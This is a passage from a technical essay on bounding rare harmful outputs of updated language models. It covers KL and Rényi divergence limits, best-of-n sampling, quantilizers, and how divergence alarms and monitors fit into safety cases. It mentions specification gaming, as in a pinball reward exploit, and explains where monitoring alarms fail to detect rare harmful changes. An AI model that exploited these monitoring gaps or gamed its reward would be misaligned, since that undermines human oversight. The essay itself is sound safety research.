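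The remedy also leaves the exact limit on q unchanged. If the trusted people themselves do something harmful once in a million times, a KL limit of 0.1 nats still allows its probability to rise to 1.2%. The remedy protects most strongly against actions the people would never take, because the probability of those actions stays at zero.

### When the reference model moves

A system that keeps learning may also replace its reference model after each update, as some of the long training runs described earlier do. Each update then stays close to the previous version, but the total KL divergence from the original reference model can exceed the sum of the limits on each update.

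Suppose the original model's probability of a harmful output, p, is one in a million, and each update may add 0.1 nats of KL divergence. The exact limit allows the first update to raise that probability to 1.2%. If the updated model becomes the new reference, the second update starts from 1.2%. The last column shows what the same total budget would allow if every version were measured against the original model.

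| Updates of 0.1 nats each | Largest harm rate, reference replaced after each update | Largest harm rate, original reference with the same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 24% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 44% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 86% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 7.8% |

If each weekly update uses the previous version as its reference, a harm that began with a probability of one in a million could become certain within two months. After the first update, the harm is no longer rare under the new reference, so raising its probability further adds much less divergence than it would if measured from the original model. In the worst case, the third version's divergence from the original model is 2.7 nats, nine times the sum of the three budgets.

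If the reference model is replaced after each update, dividing a fixed total KL divergence into more updates weakens the guarantee. When the limit per update, K, is small, each update can increase the angle arcsin(√q) by about √(K/2), where q is the probability of a harmful output. The angle is π/2 when harm is certain, so a rare harm can become certain after about π/√(2K) updates. With 0.001 nats per update, this takes about 70 updates and only 0.07 nats in total. A limit of 0.07 nats measured from the original model would keep the probability of harm to at most 0.9%.

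These worst cases assume that every update favors the same harm, which could happen if a developer trains repeatedly on the same flawed reward. Each round of ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies an output's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, n rounds with the same reward multiply it by e^(nr/β), the same as training once with a penalty of β/n. In the earlier example, where only a one-in-a-million harm earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, one round raises the harm's probability to 2.2% and a second raises it to 99.8%.

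A developer can avoid this by keeping the original model and measuring every later version against it, even if training also uses a more recent reference. The other option is to test each new reference model as thoroughly as the first, but then the developer no longer benefits from reduced testing. Limits on the likelihood ratio are easier to combine across updates because they multiply. For example, three updates that can each at most double any probability can together raise it at most eightfold.

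## Which divergences do limit rare events?

If an update makes no output more than twice as likely, it can't make any type of harmful output more than twice as likely, however rare it was. A KL limit doesn't guarantee this, because KL averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and a few enormous ratios barely change the average. Alfréd Rényi introduced a family of divergences in 1961 that lie between these two kinds of limit. Limiting them controls rare events much better than limiting KL, but it also restricts useful learning more, and the bounds still loosen as outputs get longer.

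### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order a, for any a above 1, is

D_a(Q‖P) = [1/(a − 1)] · ln Σ Q(y) · [Q(y)/P(y)]^(a − 1), summed over all outputs y.

The Rényi divergence of order a is computed by raising each likelihood ratio to the power a − 1, averaging the results over the updated model's outputs, taking the logarithm and dividing by a − 1. As a falls towards 1, the divergence approaches KL. As a grows without limit, it approaches the max divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) brings together properties of these divergences that had been scattered across the literature.

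Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, a standard property that *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) restates. A limit of 1 nat at order 2 therefore also limits KL (order 1) to 1 nat, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to 1% and reduces the probabilities of all other outputs in proportion. The harmful output's likelihood ratio is then 10,000.

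| Divergence | What it averages over Q's outputs | Value in nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL | logarithm of the ratio | 0.082 |
| Order 2 | the ratio | 4.6 |
| Order 10 | ninth power of the ratio | 8.7 |
| Max divergence | nothing (it takes the largest log ratio) | 9.2 |

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the probability ratio before averaging, so the harmful output's ratio of 10,000 becomes 9.2 and, at a weight of 1%, adds about 0.09 to the average. The order-2 divergence averages the ratio itself, so the harmful output contributes 100 and all other outputs together contribute about 1. At order 10, the harmful output accounts for almost the whole sum.

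An order-2 limit of 1 nat also restricts how often the updated model produces outputs that have become much more likely. Since the average ratio is at most e, outputs that have become at least 1,000 times more likely can make up at most 0.27% of what the updated model writes. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, they can make up to about 17%.

### The bound on a harmful event

The probability q is the average, over the reference model's outputs, of the likelihood ratio multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest. Hölder's inequality limits the average of such a product. Applied here, it gives

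q ≤ {average of [Q(y)/P(y)]^a under P}^(1/a) · {average of the indicator under P}^((a − 1)/a).

The average of the indicator is p. The average of the a-th power of the ratio is e^((a − 1)D), where D is the Rényi divergence of order a. Substituting both gives

q ≤ (p · e^D)^((a − 1)/a).

Atar and colleagues obtained this bound from a more general formula. Atar and Merhav call it the logarithmic probability comparison bound and show that it holds with equality when one distribution is the other restricted to the event. For a language model, this means the updated model writes only harmful outputs, with the same relative frequencies as in the reference model.

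The table applies the formula to a one-in-a-million harm and a limit of 1 nat. The KL row uses the exact limit.

| Limit of 1 nat on | Largest q | Multiple of p |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| Order 2 | 0.16% | 1,650 |
| Order 3 | 0.019% | 195 |
| Order 10 | about one in 100,000 | 9.8 |
| Max divergence | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 |

The other limits also fall much faster than the KL limit as the harm becomes rarer under the reference model. If the harm's probability under that model is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the KL limit roughly halves. The order-2, order-10 and max-divergence limits fall by factors of 1,000, about 250,000 and a million.

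Developers comparing published figures need to check which definition each paper uses. Atar and colleagues, and several later papers on rare events, use the divergence defined here divided by its order a, so their 1 nat at order 10 is 10 nats here.

### What each order costs

The comparison at 1 nat favors the high orders, because keeping an order-10 divergence below 1 nat is much stricter than keeping KL below 1 nat. A fairer comparison fixes the acceptable multiple of p and works out how large each divergence can be without allowing more than that. The two weighted coins again give the exact answer, because sorting outputs into harmful and harmless can't increase a Rényi divergence of any order.

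| Acceptable multiple of a one-in-a-million harm | KL (nats) | Order 2 (nats) | Order 10 (nats) | Max divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0098 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.69 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

To guarantee that the probability of harm at most doubles, the order-2 Rényi divergence needs a limit just as unrealistic for a real training run as the KL limit. It becomes useful when a developer can accept that probability growing by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Only the max divergence has a limit that doesn't depend on p, so a developer can set it without estimating how rare the harm is.

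The order-2 divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Cho and colleagues used to bound changes in safety. For two coins, the chi-squared divergence is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)], which rearranges to

q ≤ p + √[χ² · p(1 − p)].

At 1 nat, χ² is 1.72 and the limit is 0.13%, slightly tighter than the 0.16% from Hölder's inequality. The factor √p makes this limit useful for rare events.

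Limiting a high-order Rényi divergence also restricts useful changes, because the divergence doesn't depend on which outputs have become likelier. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) shows that it depends only on how much of the reference distribution's probability has a likelihood ratio above each level. Making a correct proof likelier therefore has the same effect on the divergence as making an equally rare harmful answer likelier by the same factor. If the reference model finds the proof once in 10,000 attempts and no output may become more than 100 times likelier, the updated model can find it at most 1% of the time.

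### Why rare-event researchers left relative entropy

The mathematics here comes mostly from engineering and probability theory, where researchers want to know how wrong an estimated failure rate could be if their model of a system is slightly wrong. KL divergence, which they usually call relative entropy, works well for ordinary averages, such as the mean length of a queue. The standard formula gives an upper bound on the average of any quantity g under the true distribution, equal to the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under the assumed distribution.

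Atar and colleagues explain why the KL formula is poorly suited to rare events. The probability of a rare event typically shrinks exponentially as the system grows, so it is natural to compare its logarithm under the two distributions. The KL formula has an ordinary average on one side and the logarithm of an exponential average on the other. The Rényi version has logarithms of exponential averages on both sides, so it can compare two tiny probabilities.

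The paper's example of a randomly moving particle shows how much difference this makes. The particle follows Brownian motion, the standard model of random movement, for one unit of time. Without drift, it rises above a certain high level with probability 0.0063%. The true motion has an upward drift of 0.1, which produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats and, at order a, a Rényi divergence of 0.005 × a nats.

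| Quantity | Probability of crossing the level |
|---|---|
| Assumed model, no drift | 0.0063% |
| True probability with drift | 0.0094% |
| Rényi limit at the best order, about 44 | 0.0098% |
| Exact KL limit | 0.20% |

The Rényi limit is within 5% of the true value, while the KL limit is more than 20 times the true value. The max divergence gives no limit here, because the likelihood ratio can be arbitrarily large on paths that rise far enough. The Rényi limit also holds if the drift varies with the particle's position but never exceeds 0.1.

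Dupuis and colleagues extended this work to find which order gives the best bound, and proved that no order gives an informative bound unless KL(Q‖P) is less than ln(1/p). This is because the bound is below 1 only if D is less than ln(1/p), and no order above 1 has a smaller divergence than KL. For a one-in-a-million harm, all the bounds are therefore uninformative once KL reaches 13.8 nats, the same point at which a KL budget alone allows the harm to become certain. Dupuis and colleagues also describe the max-divergence bound as much cruder than one that uses the best order. This is true when someone knows the divergence at every order, as with the particle, but nobody knows it at every order for a language model.

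According to Birrell and colleagues, KL controls only the mean of the log ratio, but a bound on rare events requires control of all its moments (its mean, its variance and the averages of its higher powers). A Rényi divergence controls them all because it averages an exponential of the log ratio. One of their applications uses the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, with very little data on the earliest failures. They consider a cap on the likelihood ratio unworkable for many such problems because it would exclude any true distribution whose extremes are more common than the fitted model's by a factor that grows without limit. A language model with a limited response length does have a largest ratio, but it may be enormous.

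They also found that the KL bound is tighter for common events and the Rényi bound is tighter for sufficiently rare ones, and they suggest computing both and taking the smaller. For example, suppose the order-2 Rényi divergence is limited to 0.1 nats. For a harm with 10% probability under the reference model, the Rényi bound from Hölder's inequality is 33% and the KL bound is 26%. For a harm with probability one in a thousand, the Rényi bound is 3.3% and the KL bound is 3.7%. The Rényi bound is looser for common events because Hölder's inequality ignores the harmless outputs. The exact chi-squared bound for the 10% harm is 20%, which is tighter than either.

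### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling shows that a KL figure can provide little information about rare harms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers gave as the method's KL divergence from the reference model, is only an upper bound. For instance, if the reference model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, although the formula grows without bound as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved the same bound under weaker assumptions about the reward and extended it to other divergences.

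Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats from the reference model. That limit alone would allow the probability of harmful output to rise from one in a million to 31%. But best-of-100 sampling can't make any output more than 100 times as likely, so the probability is at most 0.01%.

Most outputs don't come close to this cap, as their exact probabilities show. Let F be the probability that the reference model writes a response scoring no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it writes one scoring strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two responses have the same score. The software then picks y when all n responses score no higher than y and at least one of them is y, so y's new probability is

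Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

For a rare output, this is about n · Fⁿ⁻¹ times its original probability. With n = 100, only outputs in the top 4.5% by score become more likely. A harmful response with the highest score becomes 100 times more likely, and one with a median score practically disappears.

The next table compares best-of-100 sampling with the worst model that has the same KL divergence. That model produces a harmful output 31% of the time when the reference model produces it one time in a million. The best-of-100 values are Mroueh's upper limits.

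| Divergence | Best-of-100 (nats) | Limit on q that this implies | Worst model with the same KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.6 | 31% | 3.6 |
| Order 2 | 3.9 | 0.71% | 11.4 |
| Order 10 | 4.4 | 0.020% | 12.5 |
| Max divergence | 4.6 | 0.010% | 12.6 |

For best-of-100 sampling, the divergence barely rises with the order, because the KL comes from moderate increases in the probability of many outputs. The worst model's KL comes from a 300,000-fold increase in the probability of a few outputs, so a developer who could measure even the order-2 divergence could easily tell the two apart.

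### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a design with the same kind of cap before language models made best-of-n sampling common. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with an agent told to win money on the stock market. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's design, the quantilizer, ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities. With f = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what the base distribution would do.

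A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So if the base distribution causes an average of k in damage that isn't covered by the goal, the quantilizer causes at most k/f on average. The bound holds even if we don't know what the damage is.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better on this criterion. Suppose a designer knows only that the base distribution's average hidden cost is k. In the worst case, all of that cost falls on the action with the largest likelihood ratio, t, and the average cost rises to k · t, so the worst case depends only on that ratio. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that, for a given cap on the ratio, an agent gets the most of its stated goal by raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions as far as the cap allows and dropping the rest, which is quantilizing.

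The same argument shows why the max divergence is the right measure for a developer who can't list the harms in advance. A single output is itself an event, so if any output has become t times more likely, a harmful event may have too.

Another post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, recommends best-of-N sampling as a simpler and almost equally good alternative to quantilization. With N = 100, both methods make any output at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model, so they give the same guarantee about rare harms. The quantilizer's average output is at the 99.5th percentile of the score distribution, and best-of-100's is at the 99th. The quantilizer also has the higher KL, 4.6 nats against at most 3.6, so a comparison by KL would wrongly rank it as the riskier method for rare harms.

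Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games in which the stated reward differed from the intended one. In the pinball game, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were networks trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better on the intended reward than networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the flaw in the stated reward. The strictest quantilizer, trained on the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in a hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

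Carey notes that practice may fall short of the theorem because the designer has only samples from the base distribution and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. The theorem also requires an upper bound on the hidden part of the reward. Without one, a large hidden benefit from some actions could offset severe damage from others, and the average would look harmless. A hidden cost equal to the probability of a harmful event meets this requirement because a probability can't be negative.

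### Long outputs

Log ratios add up over a response, so if no token's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^d after any prefix, the probability of a T-token response can rise by at most a factor of e^(dT). Similarly, if a Rényi divergence of finite order is at most d after every prefix, it is at most dT over the whole response.

The table takes d as 0.001 nats, a strict limit, and a one-in-a-million harm.

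| Tokens | Total (nats) | q if d limits KL | q if d limits order 2 | q if d limits the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 0.16% | 2.7 in a million |
| 4,000 | 4 | 34% | 0.74% | 55 in a million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 13,800 or more | 13.8 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stricter divergences give much better limits for short and medium outputs, but all of them become vacuous at the same length. This happens quickly when the per-token cap is loose. If each token may become 10% likelier, the cap on how much likelier the whole response may become passes a factor of a million after 145 tokens. If each token's probability may double, it does so after 20. To keep the probability of harm from more than doubling over 4,000 tokens, no token may become more than 0.017% likelier. The numerical mismatch between generation and training software can exceed that. If it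 made every token of a harmful 4,000-token response 0.1% likelier, the whole response would become about 55 times likelier.

For the same reason, it matters whether best-of-n sampling selects whole responses or blocks of text. Beirami and colleagues discuss a variant that selects one block at a time and can reach similar results with a tenth as many candidates. Choosing the best of 10 whole responses can multiply a response's probability by at most 10, but choosing the best of 10 candidates for each of 20 blocks raises that cap to 10²⁰.

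Averaging the divergence over prefixes is enough to limit KL, but not higher-order divergences. Suppose two models both start one response in a thousand with a certain prefix. After it, the reference model continues harmfully one time in a million and the updated model always does. The models are otherwise identical. The order-2 divergence after that prefix is 13.8 nats, and averaging over all prefixes gives 0.014. But the order-2 divergence of the whole response is ln(0.999 + 0.001 × 1,000,000), or 6.9 nats, about 500 times the average. A developer therefore has to limit the divergence after every prefix or calculate it for whole responses.

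### Repeated updates

Ratio caps have their clearest advantage when each update becomes the reference for the next, because the caps multiply across updates. The max divergence therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, which does not hold for KL.

The table shows the highest probability a harmful output can reach if it starts at one in a million and each update may diverge from the previous version by up to 0.1 nats. The order-2 column uses the exact chi-squared formula.

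| Updates | KL | Order 2 | Max divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.033% | 1.1 in a million |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.62% | 1.2 in a million |
| 4 | 44% | 8.8% | 1.5 in a million |
| 8 | 100% | 62% | 2.2 in a million |

Order 2 only postpones the problem by a few updates, because each update starts from a harm that is less rare than before. The max divergence allows the same multiple for common and rare harms, so the multiple doesn't grow from one update to the next. With a limit of 0.1 nats per update, a year of weekly updates could raise the harm's probability about 180-fold, to 0.018%. The cap would stop limiting the harm only after 139 updates, or a little under three years. But the same limit also prevents any output, including a correct answer, from becoming more than 10.5% likelier in a week.

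### Every prompt

A max-divergence limit has to hold on every prompt. If the model becomes a million times more likely than the reference model to give some output on a single prompt, it breaks the limit, however rarely users write that prompt. This is an advantage in principle, because averaging over prompts can't mask a large change on a rare one. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, the average KL is only 0.0014 nats, but over the same mixture of prompts the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats and the max divergence is 13.8.

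These values are hard to measure, however, because they depend almost entirely on the rare prompts and outputs that a sample is likely to miss. If an update raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand, the true chi-squared divergence is about 1, but a sample with no harmful responses gives an estimate of about −0.001.

A reliable cap therefore has to follow from how the system produces its outputs, as it does with best-of-n sampling and with generation rules that limit ratios token by token. The cap of 100 for best-of-100 sampling doesn't depend on the prompt, so it also holds on untested prompts. This cap doesn't carry over to a network trained to imitate the selected responses. Such a network may match those responses closely on average and still give some rare output far more than 100 times its original probability. Beirami and colleagues note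 that this kind of imitation was part of Llama 2's training.

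## What can a divergence bound contribute to a safety case for a system that keeps learning?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the contents of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this assistant gives dangerous instructions in at most one answer in a million". Evidence includes test reports and incident logs, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

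A safety case works best when the system stays the same. Makers of aircraft software freeze it after certification, so the test results still apply to the software that flies. AI developers retrain their models, refresh the data and connect new tools, and after each change the old results apply to a system no longer in use. Many organisations also build on a model that another company can update without telling them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from use can strengthen or overturn a claim at any time.

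A developer can also argue that the new version closely resembles one that passed its tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues call this reasoning by analogy and warn that it weakens as the two systems diverge. A KL budget limits how much the new version's output distribution can differ from the tested version's, and an inequality can convert that limit into a bound on the probability of harmful outputs.

### The argument, premise by premise

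The full argument has five premises:

1. The reference model's harm rate is at most p.
2. The updated model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most K nats per answer.
3. Both statements hold for the prompts that users will send.
4. An inequality turns p and K into a limit on q, the updated model's harm rate.
5. That limit is tolerable.

Safety engineers look for defeaters, and each premise has its own. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes defeaters as attacks on the validity of a claim or its evidence.

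To support the claim that the reference model's harm rate is one in a million, the developer needs about three million judged answers without a failure. A single harmful answer in later use wouldn't refute the claim, since even that rate produces some. Four in the first million answers would be strong evidence against it, because the claimed rate would produce that many only 2% of the time. The claim also fails if the judge overlooks some type of harm, since it will have overlooked it in all three million answers.

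Log ratios summed over the updated model's own answers are evidence that the model stays within the divergence limit, but they establish this only if something about the system caps the log ratio. The premise that the model stays within the limit fails if the logged figure was a per-token average, if it measured KL(P‖Q) instead of KL(Q‖P), or if training replaced the reference model. A company that rents a model through an interface may be unable to check the premise, because doing so requires both versions' probabilities for the same text.

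The prompts in deployment will differ from those in the test set. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) gives a bound on the effect of this difference. If no prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test set, a rate measured on the test set can be at most w times as high in deployment. The same bound applies to an average divergence. A change in the mix of topics might mean a w of 3 or 10, but if an attacker sends one rare prompt over and over, w has no useful limit.

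A small divergence on the training prompts is also poor evidence about other prompts. Usama and Qadir taught two models to file science and technology news under business, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the training prompts. They counted how often the models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions on other subjects. With a penalty 25 times the usual strength, results varied even when only the random seed differed. In one pair of runs, the models learned only about half of the intended change and altered 2.1% and 8.3% of the unrelated answers. In another pair, they learned the change but altered 6.8% and 24.4%.

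The inequality is a theorem, so any mistake will be in the numbers that go into it. Whether the resulting limit is tolerable depends on how severe the harm is and how many answers the system gives.

### A weekly update and a one-in-a-million harm

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a week and learns from them, and its developer releases an updated version every Monday. Tests on the original model support a harm rate of one in a million, and each new version stays within 0.1 nats per answer of the original on every prompt. All the premises except the last are then true, and the exact KL limit on q is about 1.2%.

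At the rate found in testing, the assistant would give about one harmful answer a week, but the safety case can guarantee only that the weekly number stays below about 12,000. No developer would accept that limit for a serious harm, so the argument fails at its last premise.

Testing the new version directly takes far less evidence than deriving this limit from the KL divergence. If 250 independent answers from the new version contain no harmful one, the developer can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below 1.2%. The KL argument used three million judged answers to reach the same limit.

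The comparison is slightly unfair to the KL argument, because the developer has to repeat the direct test every week. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad update, false approvals become likely over a year of bad updates. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over 52 tests, each test needs about 580 clean answers, or 30,000 a year. The KL argument relies on one test of the original model, so its statistical error doesn't accumulate as long as the original remains the reference. But 30,000 answers is a hundredth of the three million the developer judged at the start.

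A developer who uses an ordinary confidence limit must also avoid checking the results too often. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, a tester who recalculated such a limit after every five answers and stopped at the first pass wrongly approved 33% of updates whose true rate was exactly the maximum allowed, instead of the intended 5%. Their sequential tests remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

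### A likelihood-ratio limit and a common harm

The argument is much stronger if the measure of distance is stricter or the harm is already common. Usama and Qadir derive a minimum for the average number of observations any sequential test needs. At 95% confidence, this minimum is about 3 divided by the two-outcome divergence kl(p, q), where p is the true harm rate and q is the limit to establish. The last column of the table uses this formula and assumes the update left the harm rate at p.

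| Reference model's harm rate, p | Limit on the update | Resulting limit on q | Judged answers needed to show the same directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | KL at most 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 250 |
| one in a million | KL at most 0.001 nats | 0.023% | 13,000 |
| one in a million | no answer more than twice as likely | two in a million | 10 million |
| 1% | KL at most 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 60 |
| 1% | KL at most 0.001 nats | 1.5% | more than 3,000 |

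If no answer can become more than twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the developer can use the evidence from that model to show that the weekly assistant's harm rate stays below two in a million. Testing the assistant directly could hardly match this, because it would take ten weeks to produce the ten million answers to be judged, even if every answer it gave were used.

The hard part of the safety case then becomes showing that the system stays within a set divergence from the reference model, because only the way the system generates text can guarantee such a cap. The cap would also limit useful learning as much as it limits harm.

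For a harm that already occurs in 1% of answers, such as a wrong dosage unit that a pharmacist would catch, a KL limit of 0.001 nats keeps the rate below 1.5%. A developer who accepts 1% may well accept 1.5%. If so, the developer can rely on the limit instead of judging more than 3,000 answers a week, or over 150,000 a year.

However, 0.001 nats is a strict limit for a long answer. The numerical mismatch between training and generation software could account for half of it in 1,000 tokens. The limit is more realistic for systems that return a short decision, such as a category or a yes or no. Even there, Usama and Qadir's most successful fully retrained models had an average divergence of about 0.01 nats on questions outside the intended change. They measured KL(P‖Q), and at 0.01 nats in that direction, a harmful output with a 1% probability under the reference model could still reach 3.1%.

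### Divergence as an alarm

A sudden rise in divergence can be a good warning even when the measurement is a poor guarantee against rare harmful outputs. It shows that something about the update has changed, and the developer can hold back the release until people have tested it.

Usama and Qadir provide the best evidence for this use. They made 256 versions of six models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using several kinds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct editing of facts. For each version, they measured the divergence from the original on questions outside the intended change and the share of decisions that differed. The two measures ranked the versions in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order.

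Accuracy was a much worse warning sign. After an update on medical questions, one model changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects, but its accuracy on them changed by only 1.1 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The average divergence is less informative when it is small. Among versions that changed fewer than 6% of the unrelated decisions, its correlation with the share of changed decisions fell to 0.74. Versions with an average between 0.01 and 0.03 nats changed from 1.4% to 5.2% of decisions. Checking the divergence on each question gives a better estimate. The model's decision is its most probable option, and if that option's probability exceeds the next by g, the decision can change only if the divergence on that question is at least g²/2. A lead of 0.2 requires 0.02 nats, and a lead of 0.8 requires 0.32. The share of questions that meet this threshold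 is an upper limit on the share of changed decisions, and among the same versions the two had a correlation of 0.89.

Usama and Qadir recommend using this count to decide whether an update is worth testing, but write that it is "not a substitute for the audit". Of the 99 versions where the count predicted that fewer than 10% of decisions would change, 93 changed fewer than 5%.

These results concern common changes in multiple-choice answers, and an alarm for rare harms would be much less reliable. An alarm set at 0.1 nats would not go off if an update raised the probability of a harm from one in a million to 1%. An alarm set at 0.005 nats would detect a rise to one in a thousand, but almost any useful update would also trigger it. The largest log ratios in the sample and separate averages for each kind of prompt would be better triggers, although neither can detect a change that doesn't appear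 in the sample.

Herd and Heinemann show how a safety case can use an alarm. They use safety performance indicators, which come from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. Their example is a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. From r successes and s failures, they calculate belief in the claim as r/(r + s + 2), disbelief as s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2). For the detector, these are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.1%. As the simulated car drives, a monitor checks the share of nearby cones missed in each frame. Confidence rises gradually while the readings stay within the threshold and drops immediately when they exceed it.

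A divergence alarm should be used only to lower confidence in a claim about rare harms. After 10,000 readings below the threshold, the formula gives a 99.98% belief that the divergence stays below the threshold. If the developer attached the indicator to a claim about a one-in-a-million harm instead, each week without an alarm would raise confidence in that claim, even though the readings can't show that it is true.

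### Direct tests, staged release and rollback

A KL limit can also reduce the damage a bad update does before anyone notices it. Suppose the developer sends the new version only 1% of traffic on the first day, about 1,400 answers. With the harm rate at its limit of 1.2%, about 17 would be harmful. Without the KL limit or a direct test, the developer couldn't rule out harm in all 1,400. If monitors recognise half of all harmful answers, they will almost certainly catch at least one of the 17, and the developer can return to the previous version.

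Staged release works less well for smaller increases in the harm rate. If the rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the system will probably give no harmful answers on the first day. A rollback also cannot undo some harms, such as those from weapon instructions that a user has already copied.

Once the developer has judged more than 250 answers from the new version and found them all clean, those direct tests give a tighter upper bound on that harm than the KL budget does. The budget then matters only for kinds of output that the judge doesn't look for.

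### How much weight should it carry?

The best argument for including a KL limit is that the alternatives are also incomplete. Nobody can judge three million answers every week, and a test covers only the harms its judge recognises. A KL measurement needs no judge, and when the limit holds, it applies to all sets of outputs at once. The measurement can reveal a corrupted dataset or a training run that has gone wrong in a way nobody anticipated. The worst case is also unusual, because it requires an update that uses all the allowed divergence to make a single harm more likely. Most of the reinforcement learning results described earlier show modest changes in safety.

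However, a safety case for a powerful system is mainly meant to rule out rare and severe harms, and the limit is thousands of times too high for these. Most updates may be far from the worst case, but the evidence for that comes from tests of harm and knowledge of the training process, not from the KL bound. A small divergence can also make people less careful. Usama and Qadir say the main risk of their own certificates is that people will read "certified" as "safe". In their experiments, an average could look acceptable even when answers to one group of questions changed almost completely. One edit of stored facts changed 5.3% of a model's decisions overall but about 90% of those on closely related facts.

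Their results on refusals are another warning. On 720 unsafe prompts, medical fine-tuning changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the models' decisions to refuse, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% from numerical noise alone. Adding a KL penalty on ordinary multiple-choice questions made no measurable difference to these changes in refusals, although it greatly reduced changes in the models' answers to such questions.

The objections rule out using a KL limit as the main argument that a rare harm remains rare. They are much weaker against using it to decide when to retest, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing, and the other safeguards remain in place if the limit misses a harmful change.

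### Safety-case patterns for changing systems

Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer a reusable outline, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern, for systems that change after approval. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Developers support it by showing that:

- the update followed a formal change-control procedure, with a way to roll it back
- the new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks compared with the old one
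- safety performance indicators stay within limits set in advance
- someone with authority reviewed and approved the revised safety case

The evidence consists of evaluation reports, regression tests, indicators, incident trends and approval records, each with a date and a link to earlier versions. This list doesn't include a divergence limit, though a developer could add one as an indicator.

The benchmark comparison can miss large increases in rare harms. Suppose the old version gave no harmful answers in 10,000 tests. On the same tests, the new version would have to give at least five for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If its harm rate had risen a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, it would still pass more than 99% of the time. A finding of "no significant decline" is therefore weaker evidence than an upper limit on the new version's harm rate.

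A KL budget could work for the error rates in one of the same paper's case studies. A government body tested GPT-4o as a replacement for one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. Over 200 synthetic bids, the model and a person were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The limit for acceptance was 5%. If 2.8% were the true rate, an updated model would stay within the limit as long as its KL divergence from the tested model was at most 0.007 nats per assessment. But the government body relies on an outside company's model, so it would need that company to keep the old version available and provide probabilities from both versions.

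Usama and Qadir propose certifying the changes directly. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect and publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. After training, both versions answer a sample of real prompts, and the developer counts the changed decisions outside the declared area. This needs no judge because it only compares answers. If there are no such changes, one of their tests can certify a 2% limit on their rate after 172 prompts. The limits add up over successive updates, so at 5% per update the total becomes useless after about 20 updates, or less than five months of weekly releases.

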